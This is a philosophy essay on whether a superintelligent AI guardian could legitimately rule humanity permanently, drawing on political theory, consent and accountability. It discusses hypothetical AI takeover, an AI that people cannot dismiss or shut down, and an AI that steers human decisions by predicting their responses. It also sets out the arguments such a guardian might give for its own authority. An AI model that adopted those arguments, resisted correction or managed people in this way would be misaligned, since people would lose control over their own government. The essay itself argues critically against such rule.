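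The view gives a ward less ground to object if she knows about her guardian and doesn't mind. Albert Einstein reportedly said he regarded allegiance to a government much as he regarded dealings with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most people felt that way, they would have a much weaker objection to a reformed empire. Scott Alexander's comparison of government to a service provider is close to Einstein's attitude, and contented wards might well share it.

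Affirmation can also grow after a conquest. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, but when Hawaii voted on statehood in the 1950s, 93 per cent were in favour by Stilz's figures. She concludes that such affirmation, together with reasonably just government, removes the case for restoring independence. But the ballot did not offer independence, so the result is uncertain evidence of what Hawaiians would have chosen. A guardian could likewise hold a referendum that leaves out the option of ending its rule.

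Stilz's theory gives wards a further complaint, though she does not discuss it. She thinks citizens are makers of their state because together they keep it running by paying taxes, obeying the law and cooperating with officials. A superintelligence might not need any of this help. Its wards could then approve of their institutions without helping to make them.

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it denies some people equal and reciprocal terms in how they are ruled together with others. It does this when someone imposes the arrangement, and often also in how the arrangement works. She imagines a woman whose parents forced her to marry a drunkard. They realise their mistake, end the marriage and force her to marry someone richer, more handsome and more sophisticated. The second husband is better, but the woman still has no say in whom she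 marries.

Ypi would also object to an agreement in which one side had exploited the other's ignorance. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria, while in the Māori text they gave up the government of their land but kept the full exercise of their chieftainship. A superintelligence would always negotiate with people who understood less than it did, so it would have to take special care that they knew what they were agreeing to.

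Ypi accepts that children live under rules they never agreed to. She finds this less troubling because they will grow up, look after the older generation and take charge of the household. A permanent ward has no such prospect. Someone could still ask why a superintelligence owes humans equal terms. The Libyans and the French are equal in ability, or nearly so, as are the woman and her husbands, but humans and a superintelligence would not be.

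### Wikler's puzzle

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a version of this problem in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the term of its time. Most societies let ordinary adults run their own lives but restrict some people with mild intellectual disabilities. Wikler asked what could justify this without also allowing geniuses to restrict everyone else, and he returned to the question in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009).

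Perhaps competence is relative. Suppose a woman with an IQ of 100 takes charge of the savings of a man with an IQ of 65 because she will make fewer mistakes with them. Someone with an IQ of 135 could then take charge of hers for the same reason. IQ is a crude measure, but a better one would have the same problem. If being more competent than another person is enough to justify ruling him, ordinary adults keep their freedom only because there are too few highly intelligent people to rule them all. A superintelligence could use the same argument to justify ruling all of humanity.

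The alternative is to treat competence as a threshold set by the tasks of everyday life. Anyone who can keep to a budget, understand a lease and grasp what an operation will do to her is competent enough. Further intelligence is useful, but it gives nobody, not even a genius, authority over her.

But life's tasks depend on how a society works. A man who managed well when his wages came in cash every Friday may be lost when he has to choose among forty pension funds. In a society of geniuses, ordinary contracts might be too intricate for most people alive today. A superintelligence could unintentionally raise the threshold for competence above every human by running an economy that nobody could follow. Its wards would then be incompetent by the standard a judge applies.

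But whoever makes life harder is partly responsible for the result. A library owner who replaces the ramp with stairs can't use a wheelchair user's absence as proof that she has no interest in books. A superintelligence could explain the pension funds in plain words, offer four instead of forty, or carry out whatever its ward decided. Disabled people's organisations have asked for this kind of support in place of guardianship.

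An economy simple enough for people to follow may produce less than one they can't follow. When a society makes life simpler for a minority with intellectual disabilities, some of the loss falls on other people who would have been better off with the complicated version. Under a superintelligence, all humans would be below the threshold, so the people who bore the loss would also be the ones who kept their self-rule. They might think the loss too great, which would be a reason to ask them.

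### Equality above a minimum

The threshold reply assumes that differences above the line don't affect anyone's standing. John Rawls gives a reason for this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He bases equality on moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls treats moral personality as a "range property", one that everybody above a minimum has equally. Similarly, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the centre. Someone with a better sense of justice than most may make a better judge, but has no greater claim to justice.

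Even if a superintelligence were at the centre of Rawls's circle, its wards would still be inside the circle. They would keep equal dignity, in the sense of equal authority to make claims, so the guardian would need some ground other than its superiority for ruling them.

Richard Arneson, who thinks that only results justify democracy, has objected that Rawls's line looks arbitrary. If the capacity for moral reasoning gives someone standing, it is not obvious why a greater capacity shouldn't give her more standing. A superintelligence might also base standing on capacities that it has and humans lack. Rawls's best answer is that those who can give justice are owed it in return. A human can keep an agreement with a superintelligence, recognise when the superintelligence has broken one, and complain. Being unable to follow its physics doesn't make her less able to do these things, so the stricter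 standard would exclude people who seem to have everything relevant. But this answer doesn't explain why the degree of the capacity shouldn't matter.

Ian Carter argues in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that respecting people as agents includes treating them as opaque. Once someone has the basic capacities of a moral agent, others should not grade those capacities to decide what standing she has. A clerk at a polling station checks the voter's name and does not ask whether she understands tariffs. A mother who keeps assessing whether her grown son is bright enough to make his own decisions disrespects him, even if she assesses him accurately.

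Carter's idea helps to make a case against guardianship that does not depend on the ruler having false beliefs, as colonial rulers did. A ruler can wrong people by treating even a true estimate of their abilities as a reason to rule them. A superintelligence would almost inevitably know how able its wards were, but it could refuse to act on this knowledge, as a judge disregards an inadmissible confession.

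People do assess each other's abilities above the minimum in some settings. Pilots must pass difficult tests before they may fly an airliner, and few would call the tests disrespectful. A defender of guardianship can say that governing is more like flying an airliner than like choosing your own dinner, because bad voters get other people killed. This seems a fair point against Carter, whose view protects a ward's control of her private life better than it protects her share in governing. But passengers who accept that they can't fly the plane still expect to choose where they go, and wards might likewise expect to choose what their government aims for.

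### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this gives them any right to do so. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should be in charge because he is an expert. The inference needs a further premise about why others should have to obey, and Estlund thinks that premise must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Since reasonable people disagree about who is wise, no group can claim power over the rest on the ground that it is wiser.

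Estlund's argument is harder to defend when the superiority is real. If a superintelligence had cured most cancers, doubting its grasp of medicine would be unreasonable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises a similar difficulty for the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that no identifiable group had shown the knowledge and virtue that guardians would need. A superintelligence might have at least the knowledge. Estlund's argument is stronger on questions of value, such as how much risk people should accept for more freedom, because success in medicine does not show that an AI has the right answers to those questions. His distinction between expert and boss also still applies when nobody doubts the expertise.

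The best argument for obeying a superior guardian comes from Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argues that authority is legitimate if it serves the people under it. Normally it does so if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A ship's captain has good reason to avoid sandbanks, and a harbour pilot knows where they are. If the captain weighs each of the pilot's instructions against his own guesses, he loses much of the benefit, so he should let the instructions replace his guesses. On Raz's view, the pilot's authority doesn't depend on the captain's consent.

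Raz thought his account of authority would give governments less authority than they claim. An expert on drugs, for example, might not be bound by the government's rules on drug safety if she knew more than the people who wrote them. A superintelligence would know more than every such expert, so its authority would not have this limit.

Raz later made explicit another limit on his test, which is that it applies only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. Most people would apply it to drug dosages but not to marriages, and they disagree about whether it applies to the direction of civilisation. Someone who thinks humanity should choose its own future, even if it chooses less well, will say that it does not.

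Raz also believed that many good ways of life are incommensurable, meaning that none is better than the others and they are not equally good either. If that is true of the futures open to humanity, there is no best future for a superintelligence to guide people towards. When people cannot pursue several futures at once, someone must still choose one, but a vote could do that as well as a guardian could.

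Where there are right answers, Raz's theory may well imply that people ought to obey a superintelligence, provided they can judge its record. It does not follow that they should be unable to dismiss it. A guardian could reply that dismissing it would be a serious mistake, so its order not to do so binds them too. Even if the guardian is right, it needs a separate justification for preventing them from dismissing it. A patient may make a serious mistake by leaving an excellent doctor, and may even owe it to his children to stay, but that does not by itself entitle the doctor to lock him in.

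## Whether a superintelligence could address humans as persons

A superintelligent guardian could, in principle, rule humans and still address them as persons. People with power over others often do both. A doctor who locks a patient in can tell him why, listen to his objections, and release him if the objections turn out to be right. A judge who sends a man to prison gives him reasons. If a guardian addressed its wards in this way, they could no longer complain that it only manages them. This might be harder for a superintelligence than for a judge, because its mind would be so unlike a human's.

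### Reasons that nobody could follow

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This had always been true, so nobody had needed to state it.

Rost gives two reasons people might fail to understand an AI's decision. Its reasoning is *opaque* if they can't inspect it. His example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limits. The developer kept its workings secret, but it was a simple statistical model that an expert could have followed. Reasoning is *incomprehensible* if people couldn't follow it even with every step in front of them. A judge's 200-page opinion may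 be difficult, but it isn't incomprehensible, because a diligent reader can follow it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because an AI that could think only in ways people can follow would lose the advantage that led people to put it in charge.

A superintelligence might be able to give people reasons they could check even if they could never have found them, because finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished one is correct. If a superintelligence wanted to drain a reservoir, it could perhaps point to a crack in the dam. But other decisions might rest on thousands of faint signs, none of them convincing alone. If it closed a port because it foresaw that the port's trade would help to cause a war in forty years, it might have nothing to show the dockers except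 the forecast.

Even if people could not check its forecasts, a superintelligent guardian could tell them that it was sacrificing their jobs to remove a one-in-five chance of war. They could then argue about whether this was a fair exchange. That would have some value, since Rost accepts that people mainly need to be able to judge whether a decision is morally acceptable. But they would have to take the one-in-five figure on trust, and they would want to know how accurate the guardian's earlier forecasts had been.

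Raz's test of authority relies on the same kind of record, which Rost doubts people could assess. Once the port has closed, nobody can easily tell whether there would otherwise have been a war, and the guardian could foresee and influence whatever measures people used to judge it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures reflected what people cared about.

The gap between minds causes trouble for two theories. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons that all citizens can assess, which philosophers call public reason. Pettit wants people to be able to contest the power over them, which they can't do well unless they can tell when someone is using it arbitrarily. Rost concludes that better institutions would not be enough, and that philosophers would have to rethink what justification and control could mean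 between such unequal minds. He also draws on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. A guardian might not meet this requirement even if it treated its wards as equals, because they might be unable to tell.

Rost has in mind an AI with a limited mandate. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority periodically. The contented ward's permanent guardian would have none of these limits, so it should do worse on his tests.

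One might object that Rost's assumptions guarantee his result, since he takes his tests from democratic and republican theory and applies them to something he has defined as far beyond human abilities. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for human institutions. For example, central banks largely pass the accountability test, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the legitimacy test. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could have passed them.

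His better reply is that we should ask, about each failure, whether the AI or the theory is at fault. Arneson, who judges governments only by their results, would blame the theory. Rost points out that even someone who cares only about results needs a way to measure them that doesn't depend on the ruler's word. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could know a guardian was governing well. But we have stipulated that the contented ward's guardian is governing well, and Arneson could say that this is enough, whether or not the ward can tell.

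### Knowing the answer in advance

Even if a superintelligent guardian can explain itself to humans, it might know exactly what effect each explanation would have. Suppose Nell is deciding whether to have a risky back operation. She will agree if she hears the success rate before she hears how painful the recovery is, and refuse if she hears them in the opposite order. Both facts are true and relevant, and the guardian has to mention one of them first. So does a human doctor, but the doctor doesn't know which order leads to which answer. The guardian does know, so it can hardly avoid choosing the answer for her.

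A speaker can predict how someone will respond and still address them as a person. Old friends often know what the other will say, and a good maths teacher may know which step of a proof will convince the class. The problem depends on how the speaker uses the prediction. Someone trying to persuade Nell gives her a reason because it bears on her decision, even if he expects it to lose him the argument, whereas someone managing her gives her a reason because it will get the result he wants. So we can ask whether the guardian would still have told her about the risk of infection if it had foreseen that this would put her off.

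We can also ask whether the superintelligence's reasons would still persuade Nell if she knew how it had chosen them. A proof still convinces people after the teacher admits to choosing it to convince them. Nell might be less persuaded if she learned that the superintelligence had told her the success rate first because this would make her say yes.

The guardian could tell Nell that the order in which she hears the two facts affects her answer, give her both on paper, and suggest that she sleep on it or talk to someone who disagrees, as a considerate doctor would. But if the guardian can foresee where each of these steps leads, it is choosing between a procedure that ends in yes and one that ends in no. If it let a coin toss it couldn't predict settle the order, it would no longer be choosing Nell's answer, although her answer would partly depend on the coin.

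It is also harder to say what listening means when a guardian can predict everything Nell will say, because her replies tell it nothing new. They can still affect its decisions before she gives them. A guardian that drops a plan because it foresees a good objection has responded to that objection. Another guardian might drop the plan only because it foresees that it couldn't persuade her. In both cases, Nell would see a guardian that never proposes anything she can refute, so she couldn't tell whether it was reasoning with her or managing her.

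Even a guardian that takes seriously the objections it foresees has a reason to wait for people to voice them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a related passage from the latest version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The passage concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may help him think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

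This seems right, and it applies beyond emails. A bank may be certain that a couple will sign for a mortgage, but the couple owes it nothing until they sign. Similarly, a guardian that could predict the exact result of a referendum would learn nothing by holding it. But if the guardian acted on its prediction instead, the voters would not have decided anything or had the chance to surprise it.

### Holding a superintelligence to account

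To address wards as persons, the guardian must also accept that it is accountable to them. Wards would not need to be as strong as the guardian, because on Darwall's theory a demand relies on authority, not force. But the guardian would have to treat a ward's complaint as a claim on it, and respond according to whether the claim was justified.

Human officials do this partly because others can make them. Rost divides accountability into openness, having to justify oneself, and facing sanctions. An institution can be weak on one and strong on the others. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, for example, but legislators can question its governor and eventually replace her. Rost expects all three to weaken together under a superintelligence, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's work for themselves. A committee gains little from questioning an AI if it can't tell a good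 explanation from a bad one.

Suppose, however, that a court of human judges heard complaints against the guardian, and that the guardian always obeyed its rulings by paying compensation, reversing decisions and apologising. The guardian would have to obey mistaken rulings too, or the court would only be giving advice. People would still be wards unless the court could also remove the guardian. But even if removal were the one matter the court couldn't rule on, they could hardly complain that nobody had to answer them. They would still depend on the guardian's willingness to obey, which is Pettit's objection.

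Rost considers what might make a superintelligence reliably accept correction that it could resist. Its makers could give it the right values, or build it so that it couldn't get around its limits, but nobody has shown how to do either. It might also conclude that it would govern better if it kept people's trust. Rost compares such a superintelligence to the Roman general Cincinnatus, who became dictator during a crisis in 458 BC, dealt with it in sixteen days and resigned. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to resign and could have punished him if he hadn't.

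### Who does the wrong

A superintelligence could address its wards only if it were a moral agent, meaning something that can recognise obligations and be responsible for meeting them. If it is not, its apologies, however well worded, are like the recorded apology a lift plays when it breaks down, which does not amount to apologising to anyone. Resenting it would also make little sense.

The wards might still have a complaint against the people who built the guardian, or who handed power to it, for putting everyone else under something that can't answer to them. In the same way, a farmer whose land is flooded blames the engineer who opened the sluice, not the water. A century later, the people responsible for the guardian would probably be dead. Wards born by then could still say that they had been wronged, but nobody responsible would be left to apologise or undo the wrong.

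If the guardian is a moral agent, its wards can blame it directly. They can also blame its makers, since someone who installs a despot shares responsibility for the despotism. The guardian may then have claims on people too. A being can be wronged without being responsible for anything, as a baby can, but on Darwall's theory anyone whom others can hold to account can also make demands. So a guardian that could really apologise to people could also reproach them, perhaps for creating it to serve them. Bales thinks creating it for that purpose would be wrong even if it enjoyed the work.

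*Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic entertains the idea that its model may have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) describes a rule against sustained and needless cruelty to Claude that took effect on 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases, so users may still swear at Claude when it breaks their code.

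According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 15 to 20 per cent chance that it was conscious. This is weak evidence, because training shapes a model's statements about itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea that AI could be conscious. Even if a superintelligence were conscious, that would not settle whether it could address humans as persons, since a dog is presumably conscious but nobody expects it to justify its decisions.

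Even if a guardian had moral claims on people, those claims need not include a right to rule. A governor who loses an election has a right not to be killed, but no right to stay in office. People might similarly owe a superintelligence decent treatment without owing it obedience.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about respecting people's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

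Askell and colleagues say that Claude should not undermine people who are properly authorised to check or stop it. They put this above Claude's other ethical principles because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values or mistaken views. They limit the priority to "the current period of development" and expect to revise the document as things change.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists five values, including human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants or what future society should choose. Its models must also support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down. OpenAI adds in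 *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

A permanent guardian pursues people's good on its own judgement, and they can't shut it down, so a model that followed OpenAI's rules could not be one. Claude could not be one either, at least while human oversight has priority. The rules therefore forbid a model to become such a guardian and don't cover how to be a respectful one. If people came under such a guardian anyway, its makers would have changed the rules or failed to make it follow them.

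An AI may fail to follow the rules its developer sets for it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' own published rules, using a model from the same developer as judge. Anthropic's model complied in about 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation.

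These models are now old, and Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out failures as well as successes. The judges were also sometimes too literal, marking some answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule was to give only generic advice in an emergency. So the figures don't show how often people encounter such failures in ordinary use. But OpenAI says its current models still do not fully reflect its Spec, and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

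A guardian that kept the rest of the rules would still treat its wards better than one that didn't. It would be honest with them and let Nell decide about her back. But Anthropic tells Claude to respect decisions within a user's "own life and purview", which doesn't obviously include the direction of civilisation. An AI could govern billions of people while respecting their private choices. OpenAI's warning about deciding what future society should choose covers this case better.

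In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such limits kept an AI's reasoning understandable to humans, they would deal with Rost's problem better than any rule about explaining decisions. They would also make it less likely that anyone could build the contented ward's guardian.

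Some of the rules are promises by the company rather than instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz says the new version keeps these red lines. If OpenAI broke such a promise today, customers could leave, journalists could report it, and a government could step in. None of them could do much about a guardian that the company no longer controlled. Its wards might benefit from the rules every day, but they could not enforce them if the guardian stopped following them.

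## Whether people can consent to permanent wardship

People who could not enforce an AI guardian's promises might still agree to be its wards and accept the risk that it would break them. Consent matters a great deal elsewhere, and is most of the difference between boxing and assault. If people could consent to permanent wardship, those who did would have much less reason to complain about a benevolent guardian.

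### Selling oneself to a kind master

Edwin argued against the guardian for a year and then decided in its favour. Suppose he had instead lived before the handover and wanted to sign a contract placing himself under an AI for life. Kant and Mill both thought that nobody can sell himself into slavery, and some of their reasons apply to Edwin's contract.

Kant's main argument, in the *Doctrine of Right*, is that a contract to give up one's whole freedom for another's advantage is void. Only a person can make a contract or have a duty to keep one, and someone who gave up his whole freedom would cease to be a person, so he would have no duty to keep the contract.

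Edwin, by contrast, would give up his freedom for his own advantage, and he might keep a good deal of it, including the right to marry, own a house and sue his neighbours. He would still be a person in law, so the contradiction does not arise. Loriaux, in *Kant on Civil Subordination and Duties to Self*, finds a different fault in slavery contracts. On her reading of Kant, a human being is not his own property, so he cannot let others dispose of him as they please. Edwin's guardian could dispose of him as it pleased, even though it would choose to do only what was good for him.

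Kant's account of servants fits Edwin's case better. A servant may agree only to work that the contract defines in kind and amount, because a master entitled to use a servant's powers at will could work him to death. Both the servant and the master may judge what counts as abuse. The contract cannot be for life, and either side may give notice. Edwin's guardian would never work him to death, but it alone would decide how far its authority went, and he could never give notice.

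A defender of guardianship could point out that Kant made an exception for marriage. He thought marriage lasted for life, and that a husband could rightfully command his wife if his authority rested only on his natural superiority in serving the household's common interest. The argument for a superintelligent guardian is similar. But Kant was wrong about women, and even he required husband and wife to have equal claims on each other, which a guardian and its ward would not have.

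In *On Liberty*, Mill writes of a man who sells himself into slavery, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Mill argues that one reason to leave people to their own choices is that choosing something is evidence that the person finds it desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices. If he is still with his master in ten years, that does not show that he wants to be, because he could not have left.

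This applies to a kind guardian too, since kindness does not supply the missing evidence. But in the test case we already know that the guardian is benevolent and competent, so arguably we no longer need Edwin's choices to know how he is doing. Edwin would also keep some of his freedom, and Mill admits that life constantly requires people to give up some of theirs. Mill still doubts that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to back out of.

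Refusing to enforce Edwin's contract would leave him free to obey the AI every day until he died, even though the refusal may look like the paternalism that Mill opposed. He would lose only the power to make his future self obey, which he would want only if he did not trust his future self.

### Tying oneself to the mast

People sometimes have good reason not to trust their future selves. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him even if he begged. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, called Ulysses contracts or self-binding directives. Suppose Ana has bipolar disorder and, when manic, refuses medicine and spends her savings. While she is well, she and a member of her treatment team sign a statement that doctors should treat her in hospital the next time she is manic,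 even if she objects. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

Even these modest contracts are controversial. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main concern as the difficulty of being sure, when doctors step in early, that a patient has lost the capacity to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts are usually meant to hold even when the patient is most likely legally competent.

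Ana's directive is tolerable because it covers only her treatment, and only during an episode. When she recovers, she can decide about her treatment again and withdraw the directive if she regrets it. Odysseus's restraint was also temporary, since his crew untied him once the Sirens were out of earshot.

A defender of guardianship might say that humanity is always in something like Ana's crisis, because people are permanently short-sighted and quarrelsome. But Ana was well when she signed, and if humanity is never well, it was not well when it agreed to the guardianship. The defender can reply that people may be competent to choose a ruler without being competent to rule, just as a patient can choose a surgeon without being able to operate. This is true, but a patient who is competent to choose a surgeon is normally also competent to switch to another one.

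Some acceptable arrangements are permanent. A woman can refuse in advance to let doctors keep her on a ventilator if she becomes permanently unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "precedent autonomy" for carrying out such an earlier decision. Following her directive overrules nobody, because she can no longer make a different decision. A man who donates a kidney cannot get it back, but the recipient gains no authority over the rest of his life. Edwin, by contrast, would be giving someone else authority over decisions he could still make.

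### Agreeing on behalf of later generations

Even if Edwin could bind himself, his grandchildren would not have consented. In *What is Enlightenment?* Kant imagines an assembly of clergy who swear to keep an unalterable creed so that they can be the people's guardians forever. He says their contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it. In his view, one age may not prevent the next from adding to its knowledge or correcting its errors, and later generations may reject any agreement that tries to do so.

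Kant would allow a provisional creed for a short, fixed time, provided everyone could criticise it in print. He also thinks a person may postpone their own enlightenment for a while but may not renounce it, least of all for their descendants.

An AI guardian could let people keep learning. It might teach Tomas, who was born a ward, more physics than anyone in Kant's century knew. But if the decision to have a guardian was an error, it would be the one error that wards could not correct. Kant could also answer from another essay of 1784, in which he says nature intends human beings to have only the happiness and perfection that they secure through their own reason, but that answer is weaker because few people now believe that nature intends anything.

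Every generation does some things that later ones cannot undo. People alive today cannot bring back the dodo, for example, and Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. But the German rule is meant to keep later generations in charge of their government, which a permanent handover to AI would make impossible.

In 1980 Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". He meant that adults must save certain rights for a child until she is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so later.

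Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, doubts that this argument works. Cutting off a baby's legs violates a right the baby has now, and it destroys a capacity, which is different from closing off particular options. If the right covered every option an adult might want, parents would presumably owe their child lessons in every language and musical instrument. If it covers only a reasonable range, there has to be a way to decide what is reasonable, and Feinberg gives none. In *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that any justified claims of this kind rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

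Tomas's complaint can survive this criticism. A girl whose parents never let her learn the violin still runs her own life as an adult, whereas Tomas remains under the guardian's control. If adults have a right to share in governing themselves, which Arneson would deny, the guardian violates that right when Tomas is thirty, and he does not need a special right from childhood. Feinberg's idea would add something mainly if Tomas's upbringing had left him unable to govern himself, which would be more like losing his legs than never learning the violin.

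### Tomas and the non-identity problem

A stranger objection to Tomas's complaint is that he almost certainly owes his existence to the handover. Who comes into existence depends on who has children together and exactly when they conceive them. A handover would change where people lived, whom they met and when they went to bed, so hardly anyone being born forty years later would have existed without it. Since Tomas's life is well worth living, the handover does not seem to have made him worse off, and it is hard to see how it could have wronged him.

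This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit, Gregory Kavka and James Woodward made famous in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Parfit asked how many people could truly claim they would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

The problem is a better defense for the people who carried out the handover than for the guardian. Tomas would not have existed without the handover, but he exists now and would go on existing if the guardian stepped down. He therefore has an ordinary complaint about being ruled today.

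He may have a complaint against the founders too. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, argue that you wrong someone if you violate a claim, in Darwall's sense, that she has on you, even if she is better off as a result. They use Woodward's example of a racist airline that refuses to sell an African American woman a ticket for a plane that then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved her life but still wronged her.

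Parfit replied that a person's rights are not violated if she would have consented, and that people whose lives are worth living would consent to what brought them into existence. He compared this to a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. Hurley and Weinberg answer that people's gladness about an outcome shows only that they benefited from it. They add that Parfit himself thinks a fourteen-year-old girl should wait before having a child, even though a child she had now would be glad to be alive. If the child's gladness does not make the girl's decision right, they see no reason why it should cancel the child's claim against her.

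This reply may condemn too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an enslaved couple who cannot escape. Any child they have will be born a slave, which seems to violate the child's rights, but it is implausible that the couple do wrong by having one. Wards who have children would be in a similar position.

Perhaps the wrong lies in exploiting the child. Kavka's couple who have a child in order to sell it receive $50,000, whereas the enslaved couple gain nothing from their child's slavery. By this test, founders who gave up their descendants' self-rule for their own comfort would wrong those descendants, but founders who did it to prevent human extinction might not. Either way, the reply shows only that Tomas *could* have been wronged. To have actually been wronged, he must also have a claim to self-rule, which the non-identity problem neither supports nor undermines.

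### What people would say, and what they say afterwards

Nobody can ask people who do not exist yet, but the founders might argue that anyone fully informed would agree to a handover. Doctors and families sometimes reason this way about what an unconscious patient would have decided because she cannot tell them, but people alive before a handover can speak for themselves.

Hurley and Weinberg give the example of someone who redecorates your living room exactly to your taste while you are out of reach in the Himalayas. He violates your rights even though you would have said yes. By contrast, someone may break into your cabin to survive a blizzard, but Hurley and Weinberg point out that this would be permissible even if you had put up a sign forbidding it. The emergency justifies the break-in, not your imagined consent. If handing control to AI were the only way to avoid extinction, the emergency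 might also justify that, but only for as long as it lasted, just as someone who shelters in your cabin has to leave once the blizzard is over.

It is also far from clear that fully informed people would agree. Zhou read Alexander's case for handover and still refused. If the AI supplied the facts, it could steer people's answers as easily as it could steer Nell's about her back operation.

Parfit also suggested that when people cannot consent at the time, we should try to treat them only in ways they would later endorse. This is a reasonable test for the surgeon, who has little control over what the patient will think after waking up. But a guardian can shape what its wards think, so it might pass the test whatever it did to them.

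Wards could give better evidence of consent by voting if they had information from sources the guardian did not control, a ballot with the option of ending its rule, and good reason to believe that the guardian would have to obey the result. But people who could end their guardian's rule by voting would not be wards, so the vote could give real consent only to something other than permanent wardship.

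Teslo complains that it is hard to see where most of humanity's consent comes in. The AI builder she met sounded to her as if the matter "had already been settled somewhere else and by someone else". She quotes a passage from Alexander in which "we" build a godlike AI and determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is aligned. He does not say there who "we" are, and in practice it could be a few thousand people in California.

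A world referendum would answer part of her complaint. But if 60 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people were in favour, 3.3 billion would not be. Mill thought people could settle matters by mutual agreement only if those matters concerned nobody else, which is not true of a handover. Democracies impose decisions on people who voted against them, but the losers can try again at the next election. After a permanent handover, no election could change who was in charge.

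### Twenty years or for ever

Suppose instead that the referendum put an AI in charge for twenty years, after which it was certain to leave. Many objections to wardship would still apply. People could not dismiss their ruler during that time, and it might manage them without ever giving them a reason. Those who had voted against it would have a complaint from the first day, while those who had voted for it would have a weaker one because, like Ana, they had accepted a definite term.

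Permanence would raise further objections. People who changed their minds, or who found that the arrangement had been a mistake, could never undo it. Even if the original vote were unanimous, everyone who had voted would eventually be dead, and the guardian would then rule only people who had never agreed to it.

Permanence is less troubling when the authority is narrow. Few people would object to an AI having permanent sole charge of deflecting asteroids, since they would still decide nearly everything else. They would object more if the AI could also decide how far its authority extended.

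A twenty-year term has its own dangers. People might get out of the habit of governing themselves, and a guardian that had shaped their opinions could probably win a vote to extend its rule. It would be safer to make the guardian leave on the agreed date, even if people wanted it to stay, and to let them vote to bring it back only after they had governed themselves for several years. They could then compare the two arrangements and would know whether they could still manage without a guardian.
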